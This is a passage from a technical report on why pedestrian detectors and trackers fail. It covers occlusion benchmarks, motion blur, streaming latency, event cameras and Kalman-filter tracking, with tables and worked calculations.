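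CityPersons does allow such a comparison, though mostly for older models. Feifel and colleagues list these log-average miss rates, in per cent, for people at least 50 pixels tall. A dash means they list no figure.

| Detector | Bare: up to 10% hidden | Partial: 10–35% hidden | Reasonable: up to 35% hidden | Heavy: more than 35% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepLoss (2018) | 6.3 | 13.4 | 10.9 | 52.9 |
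| Cascade R-CNN (2018) | – | – | 9.2 | 36.9 |
| CSP (2019) | 7.3 | 10.4 | 11.0 | 49.3 |
| APD (2020) | 5.8 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 46.6 |
| BGCNet (2020) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 43.9 |
| F2DNet (2022) | – | – | 8.7 | 32.6 |

APD and F2DNet have almost the same miss rate on the reasonable subset, but F2DNet's is 14 points lower under heavy occlusion. A buyer who saw only the usual reasonable-subset score would have no reason to prefer F2DNet, although it is the better choice for a street where parked cars partly hide pedestrians. Even F2DNet's miss rate is nearly four times as high under heavy occlusion as on the reasonable subset.

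### Different meanings of "heavy"

Gilroy and colleagues collected the limits that different benchmarks set for each band:

| Dataset | Middle band | Heaviest band |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech Pedestrian | 1–35% | 35–80% |
| CityPersons | up to 35% | 35–75% |
| TJU-DHD | up to 35% | above 35% |
| Tsinghua-Daimler (cyclists) | 10–40% | 41–80% |
| Multispectral Pedestrian, OVIS | up to 50% | above 50% |
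| EuroCity Persons | 40–80% | above 80% |
| KITTI | "partially occluded" | "difficult to see" |

Someone with 45 per cent of the body hidden would be in the heaviest band in the first four datasets and in the middle band in OVIS and EuroCity Persons. The percentages also measure different things. CityPersons compares the area of a box around the visible part with that of a whole-body box of fixed proportions, whereas Gilroy and colleagues base theirs on the body's surface.

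Even for CityPersons, papers define heavy occlusion differently. The heavy band ends at 75 per cent in the table above, but Feifel and colleagues include pedestrians who are up to 100 per cent hidden. *Mean Height Aided Post-Processing for Pedestrian Detection* (2024) uses an upper limit of 80 per cent for most detectors and 100 per cent for two others in the same table. It also gives CSP the same two scores as Feifel and colleagues, 11.0 and 49.3. One table is labelled as test results and the other as validation results, so one of the labels is almost certainly wrong.

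None of these bands matches the specimen requirement, so a tester would have to separately measure the miss rate at an occlusion level of 50 per cent or a little less.

### Which hidden parts matter most

Khoshkdahan and colleagues used labels for 17 points on each pedestrian's body, from ankles to eyes, to compare miss rates when each point was visible and when it was hidden. At a threshold of 0.25, averaged over the detectors, the miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when a point on the lower body was hidden. The increase was 12.2 percentage points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head.

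This matters for streets with parked cars, which mostly hide people's legs. The effect varies widely by detector, averaging about 6 points for Cascade R-CNN and 31 for the small COCO-trained YOLOv12.

The comparison does not prove that legs are more informative than heads. A car that hides someone's ankles often hides their knees and hips too, which removes much more of the body from view. Hidden eyes may only mean that the person is facing away from the camera, with everything else visible. A fairer test would hide equal areas on different parts of the body.

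Pose also affected the miss rate. It was 6.8 points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people with their legs apart or a knee bent. For people seen from the side, it was 3.0 points higher than for people facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than for people facing away. Pedestrians crossing in front of a car usually appear from the side. Each difference kept the same direction when the team excluded people less than 110 pixels tall, so small, distant figures do not explain the results.

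### Remedies and their gains

RepLoss trains detectors for crowds by adding a penalty to the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) when a box drifts towards a neighbouring person. *Mean Height Aided Post-Processing for Pedestrian Detection* reports a miss rate of 13.2 per cent for RepLoss on the reasonable subset, against 15.4 for Faster R-CNN. Under heavy occlusion, the miss rate for RepLoss still exceeded 50 per cent.

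*Density-based Object Detection in Crowded Scenes* (2025) accounts for crowding when matching candidate boxes to people during training. On CrowdHuman, this cut the miss rate by 9.5 points for FCOS and 6.7 for RetinaNet, both one-stage detectors, but by 1.2 for a two-stage detector. A version of non-maximum suppression that adapts to crowding added about 1 to 2 points of AP and left the miss rate roughly unchanged.

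Part-based detectors look for visible body parts separately or give them more weight. MGAN+, which learns to concentrate on visible regions, scored 39.7 per cent on heavy occlusion in the same CityPersons comparison, where lower is better, against 49.3 for CSP. The two scored equally on the reasonable subset. The gain may not carry over to other streets. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested the related MGAN on EuroCity Persons images, it missed 41.9 per cent of pedestrians at a threshold of 0.25, more than any other detector in their study.

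Compositional models represent an object as an arrangement of parts and allow for some of those parts being hidden. *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context* (2025) describes models built to withstand occlusion as effective but too slow for real-time detection. That rules them out for emergency braking, though they might work for a video alarm where a one-second delay is acceptable.

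**Changing or removing non-maximum suppression.** Detectors that run without non-maximum suppression avoid the error in the worked example, but the network must still distinguish two overlapping people. According to *CrowdQuery* (2025), early transformer detectors had difficulty in crowds even without this step. Sapkota and Karkee warn that removing it alone does not solve severe occlusion.

*Order Matters* (2026) tests a method that lets competing candidates suppress each other inside a transformer detector. The method raised AP on CrowdHuman by 0.8 to 1.1 points. Adding ordinary non-maximum suppression (IoU limit 0.7) to the original detectors lowered AP by 0.1 to 0.3 points because it removed some correct boxes.

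Wang and colleagues kept the usual approach but lowered the scores of boxes with uncertain edges. Together with two changes to the feature maps, this raised recall on CrowdHuman from 67.8 to 71.3 per cent and precision from 83.8 to 85.8 per cent. Moving the threshold rarely raises both, so the network itself had improved. On CityPersons, recall rose by only 1.6 points.

Developers can simulate occlusion by covering parts of the training images with blank patches or grids. Onyenweaku and colleagues found that this raised YOLOv8x's AP on hard KITTI cases by 0.041, but a similar method lowered it on hard CityPersons cases by 0.004. Neither method improved the results in Lagos. Training on CityPersons instead of KITTI raised the AP there from 0.45 to 0.74, a much larger gain than any occlusion method gave. The two datasets differ in many ways, so the test does not show which difference caused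 the gain.

The training added artificial occlusion only when more than half of the person stayed visible, so it may not have prepared the detector for heavier occlusion. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) reports a similar limit in a different task, estimating which way an object faces. Its model, trained with random patches, did best among those compared when 20 to 40 per cent of the object was hidden, but not when 60 to 80 per cent was hidden.

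Earlier video frames may show parts of an object that are hidden now. *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context* cites work in which adding information from other frames improved Faster R-CNN's performance on occluded objects in video. A tracker can also keep estimating the position of a person it has already detected during a short gap in detections. Neither method helps with the child in the earlier example, because the child has not been in view before and there is no time to wait for more frames.

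**Recognising occlusion.** A system can respond more cautiously if it knows that a person is partly hidden, even when it cannot improve the detection. To recognise occlusion, Onyenweaku and colleagues compare two estimates of the person's distance. The first uses the height of the bounding box, which changes little under occlusion if the detector guesses the whole body correctly. The second uses a network that estimates the distance to each visible surface, and the nearest surface inside the box often belongs to the object in front. The two estimates were 10.5 and 10.7 m for one visible pedestrian, and 20.8 and 13.6 m for an occluded one.

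The method ranks detections by multiplying the nearest distance in the box by the box's height in pixels. A low result suggests occlusion. When comparing a heavily hidden pedestrian with a visible one from the KITTI dataset, it ranked them correctly about 91 per cent of the time. It needs no occlusion labels, but it can only assess people the detector has found. On the team's own robot recordings, it did no better than flagging the smallest boxes. The distance network also took over six seconds per image on a laptop processor.

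### Dirt, water and scratches on the lens

A mark on the lens can completely hide a distant person but only partly hide a nearby one. With the camera used in the earlier examples, a spot 60 pixels tall covers the full height of a 1.8 m person at 30 m but only a third of it at 10 m.

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025, *Descriptor*) created Occluded nuScenes to test this kind of fault. They added artificial dirt, water, scratches and a translucent haze to the camera images in nuScenes, a set of street recordings from cameras, radar and a laser scanner. They also wrote programs that remove or distort radar and laser measurements. Dirt changed the images more than water did, because it covered areas completely while water mainly smeared them.

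Under these faults, the AP of BEVFusion, which combines cameras with the laser scanner, fell from 56.6 to 48.6 per cent, a relative loss of 14 per cent. SimpleBEV, which marks the area that vehicles occupy, lost 28 per cent of its score. A blocked lens can therefore seriously reduce performance. However, the published figures do not separate light dirt from heavy dirt or give a result for pedestrians, and artificial dirt only approximates real dirt. An engineer would need tests with the actual camera to decide when the system should switch itself off.

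### People who are completely hidden

Changing the detector cannot make it find a person who is completely hidden. The system can only infer from context, such as a ball rolling into the road or a bus at a stop, that someone may be there. Feng and colleagues found much less research on predicting fully hidden people than on detecting partly visible ones. Such a prediction may justify slowing down, but it cannot confirm that the road is clear.

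A camera in another position can show an object that is hidden from the first. In the most crowded of He's simulated scenes, the target was visible from the fixed camera only 12 per cent of the time, but it was always visible from at least one of 24 other camera positions. A building site with a known blind spot can install a second camera on the other side. A car passing parked vehicles usually has only its own view, so it has to slow down or leave more room.

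## How detectors fail on fast-moving objects

Detectors also miss people who are in plain view but moving fast. The camera collects light for several milliseconds, so a moving person looks blurred in the image. The detector also gets no information about what happens between frames. It then needs time to process each frame, so its boxes mark where people were when the camera took the picture. These problems need different fixes, and fixing one can make another worse.

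### How long the smear is

A camera's focal length f, expressed in pixels, converts positions in the world into positions in the image. A point X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres away appears f·X/Z pixels from the centre of the image. If the point moves sideways at speed v during an exposure of t seconds, X changes by v·t, so:

blur length in pixels = f·v·t/Z

The camera in the earlier examples has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If someone runs across its view at 5 m/s, 10 m away, a 10-millisecond exposure blurs their image by 5 pixels, and a 30-millisecond exposure at night blurs it by 15. A person 0.5 m wide covers 50 pixels at that distance, so the blur grows from a tenth of the body's width to nearly a third.

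Those proportions hold at any distance and with any lens, because the smear and the body grow or shrink by the same factor in the image. The child in the requirement runs at 2.2 m/s and appears 0.4 m wide, so the smear is about 6 per cent of the child's width by day and 17 per cent at night. Blur is therefore a smaller problem for this child than for a sprinter or a cyclist.

Turning the camera blurs the whole image, including objects that stand still. At 20 degrees per second, a 30-millisecond exposure blurs the middle of the image by about 10 pixels, whatever the object's distance. That is half the width of the pedestrian at 36 m in the first example, so rotation harms detection of distant people most.

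### What blur does to detection

Sayed and Brostow (2020), in *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection*, added simulated camera-motion blur to 5,000 COCO images and ran Faster R-CNN on them. The full camera path was nominally 96 pixels long, and the five exposure lengths covered 4, 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent of it. The table gives AP, in per cent, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

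| Detector | Sharp | 4% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 | 51.0 | 32.6 | 15.8 | 8.8 | 4.6 |
| Original, after deblurring the image | 55.5 | 49.2 | 42.1 | 30.3 | 12.7 | 6.3 |
| Trained on blurred images | 56.5 | 54.9 | 52.4 | 46.9 | 37.6 | 31.4 |
| Several detectors for different blur | 58.6 | 56.6 | 53.8 | 47.7 | 40.2 | 35.9 |

Based on path length alone, the 5-pixel smear in the example is near the mildest exposure, and the 15-pixel smear is between the second and third. This comparison is rough because a winding path smears an image less than a straight path of the same length, and the same smear affects small objects more than large ones.

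The experiments tested five possible causes of the lost accuracy, each with its own remedy. One is that blur destroys detail, in which case sharpening the image first should help. A deblurring network nearly doubled the score at the middle exposure, but it was slow and barely helped at the longest exposure. On three other sets of blurred images, its effect ranged from a gain of 7 points to a loss of 17.

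Blur in one direction removes texture mainly along that direction, so Sayed and Brostow also tried shrinking the image in that direction. At the longest exposure, this method scored 31.4, no better than ordinary training on blurred images, even though they gave the method the exact shape of the blur. General methods for handling unfamiliar images did worse. AugMix, which trains a detector on mixtures of distorted images, scored 8.2, and adjusting the network's internal statistics to each test image scored 4.4.

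Incorrect training labels mattered more. Motion blur shifts and widens an object in the image, so a box drawn on the sharp image no longer fits it. Training with off-centre boxes lowered the score at the longest exposure from 31.4 to 25.7. Sayed and Brostow widened the boxes to cover the whole smear, in both training and scoring, and the detector then reached 38.4, compared with 5.2 for the original detector.

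The last proposed cause was that one network cannot learn all kinds of camera blur equally well. To address this, a small extra network estimated the blur in each image and chose one of four specialised detectors. This combination scored 35.9 at the longest exposure, or 43.8 with widened boxes. It lost no accuracy on sharp images, where the single detector trained on blur lost 2 points.

When motion blur widens a detection box, the person looks wider than they are, and the box's centre marks where they were halfway through the exposure. With a 30-millisecond exposure, a person running at 5 m/s is 7.5 cm past that point when the exposure ends. This error is less serious for a safety alert than failing to detect the person.

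Real blur lowered the detector's score less than the worst artificial blur did. On photographs from a pair of cameras that took a sharp and a blurred picture at the same time, the original detector's score fell from 42.4 to 29.0, and the best remedy raised it to 36.8. The boxes treated as correct in this test came from another detector, run on the sharp pictures. Nearly all the evidence also concerns a moving camera, whereas when someone runs past a fixed camera, the person blurs but the background stays sharp. Chen et al. (2026), in *BOCCHI*, collected 633 real photographs of such local blur, arguing that common artificial blur does not resemble the real kind. Their collection tests whether software can find the blurred area, so it does not measure how often detectors miss people.

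Blur still makes newer detectors less accurate, although the size of the effect varies between tests. *OD-VIRAT* (2025), a surveillance benchmark, found that the strongest of five blur levels cut the score of Deformable-DETR, a transformer detector, to about a third. In *Robust Onion* (2026), motion blur had little effect on detectors that find objects from text descriptions, because the blur in that test barely changed the images. A supplier's claim that a detector withstands blur is therefore of little use unless the supplier also gives the length of the smear in the test images.

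In *LOVON* (2025), a YOLO detector on a running legged robot failed to recognise its target in many frames, although the target stayed in view. The robot's software measured the sharpness of each frame and replaced blurred frames with the last sharp one. Together with smoothing the confidence scores, this raised the share of usable frames by about 25 per cent. Reusing an old frame may suit a robot that follows a target, but a hazard alert would then rely on older information. At 30 frames a second, each replaced frame makes that information 33 milliseconds older.

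### What happens between two frames

According to Gehrig and Scaramuzza's *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras* (2024), driver-assistance cameras take 30 to 45 frames a second, which leaves 22 to 33 milliseconds between frames. If a child steps out just after one frame, the detector receives no image of the child until the next. The car in the earlier example, travelling at 40 km/h, had 0.06 seconds to spare, and waiting for the next frame could use up more than half of that.

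Detection takes longer when the system needs several frames to confirm an object. Gehrig and Scaramuzza put the total delay at 0.1 to 0.5 seconds in uncertain cases, such as a partly hidden or badly lit person. A pedestrian running at 12 km/h covers 0.3 to 1.7 m in that time.

Fast movement also reduces the overlap between an object's boxes in successive frames. At 30 frames a second, a person running at 5 m/s moves 17 cm between frames, a third of the body's width. If the two boxes are the same size, their IoU is then only 0.5. This makes tracking harder, and a box that is one frame old only just meets the overlap most benchmarks require.

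### Results that are out of date on arrival

An ordinary benchmark compares a detector's boxes with the labels for the frame it processed, however long the processing took. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) proposed a measure called streaming accuracy. For each new frame, the benchmark compares the labels with the latest output the system had finished by the time that frame arrived. It then calculates AP from all these pairs as usual.

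Suppose a detector takes 80 milliseconds per image, the camera runs at 30 frames a second, and the detector always starts on the newest frame. The table shows this case for a person running across the view at 5 m/s.

| Time of scoring | Latest finished output comes from | Age of output | Distance the runner has moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | frame at 0 ms | 100 ms | 0.50 m |
| 133 ms | frame at 0 ms | 133 ms | 0.67 m |
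| 167 ms | frame at 67 ms | 100 ms | 0.50 m |
| 200 ms | frame at 67 ms | 133 ms | 0.67 m |
| 233 ms | frame at 67 ms | 167 ms | 0.83 m |
| 267 ms | frame at 133 ms | 133 ms | 0.67 m |

The runner is 0.5 m wide, so the old box never overlaps the runner's current position. Each detection was perfect for its own frame but counts as both a miss and a false positive. For someone walking at 1.4 m/s, a detection passes the test when the output is 100 milliseconds old (IoU 0.56) and fails at 133 milliseconds (IoU 0.46).

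Li and colleagues applied this test to Argoverse-HD, a set of street videos from two US cities with labels on all 30 frames of each second. They used 24 videos, totaling about 15,000 frames, and ran the test on a single graphics processor of the time. The scores below are AP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| System | Time per image | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector, ordinary scoring | 700 ms | 38.0 |
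| Same detector, streaming | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector on small images | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Best compromise between speed and accuracy | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| With better scheduling | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| With tracking and forecasting as well | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| With larger images | 93 ms | 17.8 |
| With simulated unlimited computing | 93 ms | 20.3 |

The fast detector could process each frame before the next one arrived, but only when images were reduced to a fifth of their width and height, so it missed most small objects. Being this fast is therefore a poor reason to choose a detector if the speed makes it too inaccurate.

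Better scheduling sometimes meant leaving the detector idle until the next frame arrived. In the example above, the detector becomes free at 160 milliseconds, when the newest frame is already 27 milliseconds old and the next is due in 7. If the detector waits for the next frame, the output available at 267 milliseconds is based on a frame that is 100 milliseconds old instead of 133.

Forecasting gave the second-largest gain, after the choice of detector. The system tracked each object and moved its box to the object's predicted current position, which took less than 2 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Forecasting also made a slower, more accurate detector worthwhile by making up for part of the extra delay.

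Part of the fall in average precision (AP) from 38.0 to 6.2 comes from strict scoring, because a slightly shifted box fails the higher IoU limits but may still be good enough for braking. However, AP also fell from 60.5 to 11.1 when scored only at an IoU limit of 0.5. Detectors still did worst on small objects, such as a person far ahead of a fast car. Even with unlimited computing, AP for small objects was 4.0, compared with 17.0 under ordinary scoring.

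Faster detectors have since closed much of the gap. In *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022) used a detector that took about 19 milliseconds per image, so each output was one frame out of date. They trained it to predict the next frame's boxes from the last two frames, and it reached a streaming AP of 36.1. Without forecasting, the original detector scored 31.2 under streaming and 38.3 under ordinary scoring. A version of the forecasting detector with larger images and extra training data reached 42.3.

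### Three-dimensional detection on a vehicle's computer

Delay becomes a problem again when detectors estimate positions on the road instead of drawing boxes in an image. In *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested systems that locate objects in three dimensions using six cameras on a car. They allowed for processing times that vary from frame to frame and scored each output over the whole period until the next one was ready. An output's age can then reach twice the processing time.

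On a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for vehicles and robots, their system processed 1.8 frames a second with a mean AP of 0.353. An earlier system, StreamPETR, processed 2.1 frames a second with a mean AP of 0.299. On a powerful desktop graphics processor, the scores were closer, at 0.403 and 0.391, so the method helped more on the slower hardware.

Their tests on the Jetson compared remedies for slow processing. Leaving each object at its last known position scored 0.304, and moving it on at constant velocity scored 0.331. Software that sped up processing to 3.4 frames a second scored 0.334, and the full method, which predicts a path for each object, scored 0.353. Constant-velocity forecasting thus gained nearly as much as running almost twice as fast. None of these remedies makes the system fast enough for the specimen requirement, which allows 0.25 seconds between a child becoming half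 visible and full braking. At 1.8 frames a second, processing a single frame takes 0.56 seconds.

Other driving software is faster. *ADPerf* (2025) measured two open driving systems and found that detection in camera images took 8 milliseconds on average, while three-dimensional detection from laser-scanner data took 116. The three-dimensional detection took longer when it found more objects, so a latency figure from an empty road may be too low for a school entrance, where a late alert is more likely to matter.

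Researchers have extended the streaming test to other tasks. *Understanding Dynamic Scenes at Gigapixel Scale* (2026) applies it to tracking in very large drone images, where processing takes seconds per frame. According to *4DSegStreamer* (2025), most earlier methods forecast one frame ahead, while a few adjust the forecast to the actual processing time. Adjusting the forecast suits a computer whose speed varies. Studies that use the original videos still don't always report streaming scores. *Spiking Neural Networks Incrementally Track Firing-Rate Networks* (2026) uses Argoverse-HD but reports ordinary AP, so a buyer has to check which score a supplier quotes.

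### Why forecasts fail at a sudden start

Without a forecast, a detector output that is t seconds old misplaces a person moving at speed v by v·t. A constant-velocity forecast removes this error if the person moves steadily. If the person starts, stops or turns with acceleration a after the last processed frame, an error of about ½·a·t² remains.

At the earlier example's acceleration of 4 m/s², the error is only 2 cm after 0.1 seconds. It grows with the square of the delay, so halving the delay cuts it to a quarter. In practice the error is somewhat larger, because the tracker takes several frames to register a change in velocity.

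A slow system is unlikely to work in this case. With the Jetson's processing time, an output can be 1.1 seconds old before the next one replaces it. In that time, a child who starts running just after the camera takes the picture, accelerates at 4 m/s² and levels off at 2.2 m/s covers 1.8 m. If the child started 1.5 m from the car's path, the system's output would still show the child at the kerb when the child was already in front of the car.

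Learned forecasts do better than simple ones on average. When Yang and colleagues doubled the apparent speed of their videos by skipping frames, streaming AP was 24.9 without a forecast, 31.8 with a constant-velocity forecast and 33.3 with a learned forecast. Skipping frames makes steady movement faster but adds few sudden starts, so the result is weak evidence of how well these forecasts would handle a child who begins to run. A learned forecast might detect a lean or a raised foot, but only if the system has already processed a frame that shows it.

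Forecasts cannot help with people who did not appear in any earlier frame, and training for high streaming AP may make the detector slightly worse at placing boxes around them. Yang and colleagues gave fast-moving objects extra weight in training and newly appearing objects less, because that produced the highest overall streaming AP. Giving new objects more weight lowered it from 36.1 to between 35.0 and 35.4. The weighting affects only box placement, so it does not necessarily cause missed detections. Developers of alerts for pedestrians who suddenly come into view should still test those cases separately and perhaps reverse the weighting.

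### Shorter exposures and more frames

Blur is the easiest of these faults to limit in advance. To keep the smear within a tenth of a person's width, the exposure must not exceed 0.1 × width ÷ speed, which is 10 milliseconds for a person 0.5 m wide running at 5 m/s. Cutting a night exposure from 30 milliseconds to 10 removes two thirds of the light, and amplifying the weaker signal makes the image noisier. In *OD-VIRAT*, strong random noise reduced Deformable-DETR's score about as much as strong blur did. At a building site, the operator can avoid having to trade blur for noise by adding lamps.

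Raising the frame rate from 30 to 120 frames a second cuts the longest wait for a new frame from 33 to 8 milliseconds, and the time to confirm a detection over three frames from about 100 to 25 milliseconds. Gehrig and Scaramuzza estimated that if a detector's boxes stay in place between frames, its score falls by 6.9 points by the end of the gap at 30 frames a second and by 0.7 at 120. However, the camera produces four times as much data at the higher rate, and a detector that needs 19 milliseconds per image can process fewer than half of the frames.

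### Event cameras

Each pixel in an event camera independently reports when its brightness changes by more than a set amount, instead of the whole camera taking pictures at fixed intervals. Each report gives the time to about a microsecond and whether the brightness rose or fell. Fast movement therefore causes little blur, and a still scene produces little data. However, such cameras can miss slow-moving objects, as the University of Zurich's *Bio-Inspired Cameras and AI Help Drivers Detect Pedestrians and Obstacles Faster* points out. A fixed event camera may report almost nothing about a person who is standing still.

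Gehrig and Scaramuzza combined an event camera with an ordinary camera running at 20 frames a second. A convolutional network detects objects in each frame, and a second network adjusts those detections as new events arrive, recomputing only what the events affect. If nothing changes, the detections from the last frame remain.

The pair of cameras matched the 0.2-millisecond latency of a camera running at 5,000 frames per second, with only 4 per cent more data than one running at 45. That latency is the time from a change in the scene to the sensor's output, and excludes the detector's computing time. The method needed about a ten-thousandth of the arithmetic of earlier methods but ran only 3.7 times faster, and Gehrig and Scaramuzza expect further gains to need specialised hardware. Sending the events to the computer can also take 4 to 6 milliseconds in the worst case, though this happens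 mainly in still scenes.

One test on recorded drives measured detection accuracy over the 50 milliseconds between two camera images. A system combining images with event-camera data scored 0.7 points higher at the end of that interval than at the start. An image-only detector lost 10.8 points when its boxes stayed in place and 6.4 points when a constant-velocity forecast moved them. The event data thus helped most with movements that a simple forecast gets wrong, such as a stumble.

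This comparison left out every object that appeared or disappeared between the pictures, so it does not cover the child behind the parked car. About 30 per cent of the test images contained at least one such object. Example images show the system finding cars and pedestrians before the next picture was taken, but they do not give a miss rate. The labels also came from automatic tracking in the ordinary camera's images. People then removed false boxes, but this would not add anyone the tracker had missed.

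An event camera can directly speed up an alert by at most one frame interval, or 33 milliseconds compared with a camera running at 30 frames per second. The saving could be larger if the tracker confirmed a person from events without waiting for three pictures, but a test would have to show that this does not raise too many false alarms. Event-based detectors also take time to compute, so their results can still be late. *Bend the Clock* (2026) addresses this with an event-based detector that predicts where objects will be when its output becomes available. That prediction depends on what the sensor has already recorded.

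## How trackers lose objects

An alert can come late even when the detector finds a person in most frames. The tracker has to link those detections into one object with a velocity, and a sudden turn or a few missed frames can break the link.

### Predicting and matching boxes

Many current trackers build on SORT, which Bewley, Ge and colleagues introduced in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (2016). *An Analysis of Kalman Filter based Object Tracking Methods* (2025) calls it the foundation of the other trackers it reviews. SORT stores seven numbers for each object:

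x = [u, v, s, r, u̇, v̇, ṡ]

Here u and v are the position of the box's centre in pixels, s is the box's area and r is its ratio of width to height, which SORT treats as constant. The dotted letters are rates of change. The prediction for the next frame assumes constant velocity:

u(next) = u + u̇·Δt

The same formula applies to v and s. A Kalman filter makes this prediction and then corrects it with the next detection. The filter also estimates its own uncertainty, which grows with each prediction and shrinks with each detection. For a single coordinate, the correction is:

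new estimate = prediction + K × (detection − prediction), where K = P/(P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction, and R is the variance of the detector's error. If both are 4 square pixels, K is 0.5, so a prediction of 100 and a detection at 106 give a new estimate of 103. The filter also uses the difference between the detection and the prediction to correct the velocity.

To match predictions with detections, SORT computes the IoU of every possible pair. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard assignment method, then chooses the set of pairs with the highest total IoU. SORT rejects any pair whose IoU is below a minimum, called the gate. *Observation-Centric SORT* (Cao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) sets the gate at 0.3.

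A detection that matches no existing track starts a new one with zero velocity. The tracker reports the new track only after several matched frames (three in the examples below), which filters out many false positives. When a track has no matching detection, the tracker keeps moving it at its last estimated velocity until it deletes the track. Bewley and colleagues deleted tracks after a single missed frame, partly because they found that constant velocity predicted real movement poorly. They did not handle occlusion specially because they considered it very rare. In Dollár and colleagues' traffic video, however, most pedestrians were at least partly hidden at some point.

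### A sudden turn

Suppose a child 0.4 m wide runs across the view 10 m from the camera used in the earlier examples, so the child's box is 40 pixels wide. The child suddenly turns back, and the next detection appears 25 pixels from the predicted box. If both boxes have the same size and height in the image:

IoU = (40 − 25)/(40 + 25) = 15/65 = 0.23

The match scores below the threshold of 0.3, so the tracker rejects it even though the detector found the child. The tracker then starts a second track at zero velocity, which needs two more frames before the system can use it. The old track keeps moving in the child's previous direction until the tracker deletes it.

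With a gate of 0.3, a prediction can be wrong by at most 54 per cent of the box's width, which here is about 21 pixels, or about 21 cm at 10 m. A child who runs at 2.2 m/s and instantly reverses is 15 cm from the predicted position after one frame at 30 frames a second, and 29 cm away after two. The tracker therefore keeps the match if the detector finds the child in every frame, but loses it if the detector misses the child in the first frame after the turn. At 10 frames a second, the error is 44 cm after one frame, and the boxes no longer overlap.

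New tracks are even easier to lose. They start at zero velocity, so the second detection has to overlap the first. In the earlier example of a person running at 5 m/s, the boxes still overlap enough at 30 frames a second. At 10 frames a second the runner moves 50 cm between frames, a full body width, so every detection starts another track and none is ever confirmed. Cao and colleagues had this problem with cars in KITTI, which has 10 frames a second, and note that it generally affects trackers that match by IoU. Adding other cues, such as the object's appearance, can help.

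### Waiting for three detections

If a tracker deletes a track after one missed frame, an alert that requires three matched frames requires three in a row. If the detector finds a person in each frame with probability p (its recall), independently of the other frames, the chance that it finds them in all of the first three frames is p³. This is 51 per cent at a recall of 80 per cent, and 6 per cent at a recall of 40 per cent.

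The average wait for three detections in a row is 1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³ frames, where p is the detector's recall. At 30 frames a second, that is 0.16 seconds at 80 per cent recall and 0.8 seconds at 40 per cent. The specimen requirement leaves about 0.1 seconds, or three frames, for confirmation, so a detector with 80 per cent recall would miss the deadline in about half of all encounters.

In real video, detections in successive frames are not independent. The same parked car hides the same part of the child from one frame to the next, and the child's pose barely changes in 33 milliseconds, so the detector will probably repeat its previous hit or miss. This raises the chance of three detections in a row above p³. In the extreme case, a detector with 40 per cent recall finds the same 40 per cent of people in every frame and never finds the rest, so the chance is 40 per cent instead of 6 per cent.

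But in the extreme case, waiting brings no improvement. After a second, the detector with 40 per cent recall would still have confirmed only 40 per cent of people, compared with 72 per cent if frames were independent. Assuming independence therefore underestimates how many people the detector confirms in the first three frames and overestimates how many it confirms after a longer wait.

A person who comes out from behind a car is most hidden in the first few frames, so recall averaged over a whole video overstates how reliably the detector finds them in those frames. An engineer should use the recall measured at the occlusion level present when alert timing starts.

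A looser rule confirms more real objects but also lets through more false positives. Suppose the tracker accepts any three detections out of five, and frames are independent. The chance of confirming an object within five frames then rises from 72 to 94 per cent at 80 per cent recall, and from 14 to 32 per cent at 40 per cent recall. For a ghost box that recurs in the same place with a probability of 10 per cent per frame, the chance rises from 0.3 to 0.9 per cent.

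### Drift, swapped identities and lost velocity

When something hides a person completely, the tracker can only keep moving the box at the last estimated velocity, so any error in that velocity makes the position error grow with each frame. Cao and colleagues calculate this error for a simple tracker that estimates velocity from two successive positions. If each position has a random error of σ pixels, the predicted position after T frames without a detection has a typical error of √2·σ·T. For example, if σ is 1 pixel, the typical error after ten frames is about 14 pixels.

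They say the shift can become as large as the person, but their example pedestrian is about 50 pixels wide, and the typical error is a little over a quarter of that. A Kalman filter that has followed someone for longer should also be more accurate than an estimate from only two positions.

A change of movement behind the obstacle causes larger errors. If a person walks behind a van at 1.4 m/s and stops there, the predicted box is 28 cm from the person after six frames, which is more than a gate of 0.3 allows for someone 0.5 m wide. After a second, the error is 1.4 m, and the system may predict that the person is walking out in front of the car.

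An identity switch occurs when the tracker attaches one person's detections to another person's track. *Occlusion-Aware SORT* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains that when one person partly hides another, their boxes overlap strongly and the hidden person's box becomes less accurate. Small errors can then give the wrong pairing of detection and track a better overlap than the right one. A switch between two people walking side by side hardly matters for an alert. But if one is walking along the pavement and the other is stepping into the road, the track of the person stepping into the road may show movement along the pavement for the next few frames.

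A track that restarts loses its velocity history, so its first new velocity estimates are poor. For the pedestrian 36 m away in the first example, 1 pixel corresponds to 3.6 cm. If the position in each frame is wrong by about 1 pixel, a velocity calculated from two successive frames is typically wrong by 1.5 m/s, which is more than walking speed. Using positions ten frames apart reduces the error to 0.15 m/s but takes a third of a second. A faster camera confirms the track sooner but makes velocities from successive frames even noisier, because the same pixel error is divided by a shorter time.

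### Trackers that allow for occlusion and changing motion

OC-SORT, a newer tracker by Cao and colleagues, repairs a track once a lost person reappears. It draws a straight line between the last detection before the gap and the first one after it, then reruns the filter as if the detector had found the person along that line. This removes much of the velocity error that built up during the gap. OC-SORT also favours matches that continue in the same direction, and it compares unmatched detections with the place where each lost person was last seen, which helps when someone has stopped.

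OA-SORT, a tracker by Li, Ma and colleagues, estimates how much of each person is hidden behind someone else. When two boxes overlap, it assumes that the person whose box reaches lower in the image is nearer, and it measures how much of the other person's box the overlap takes up. It then makes heavily covered tracks less likely to be chosen as matches. When a detection has a low score and the person was recently covered, the tracker's filter relies more on its own prediction.

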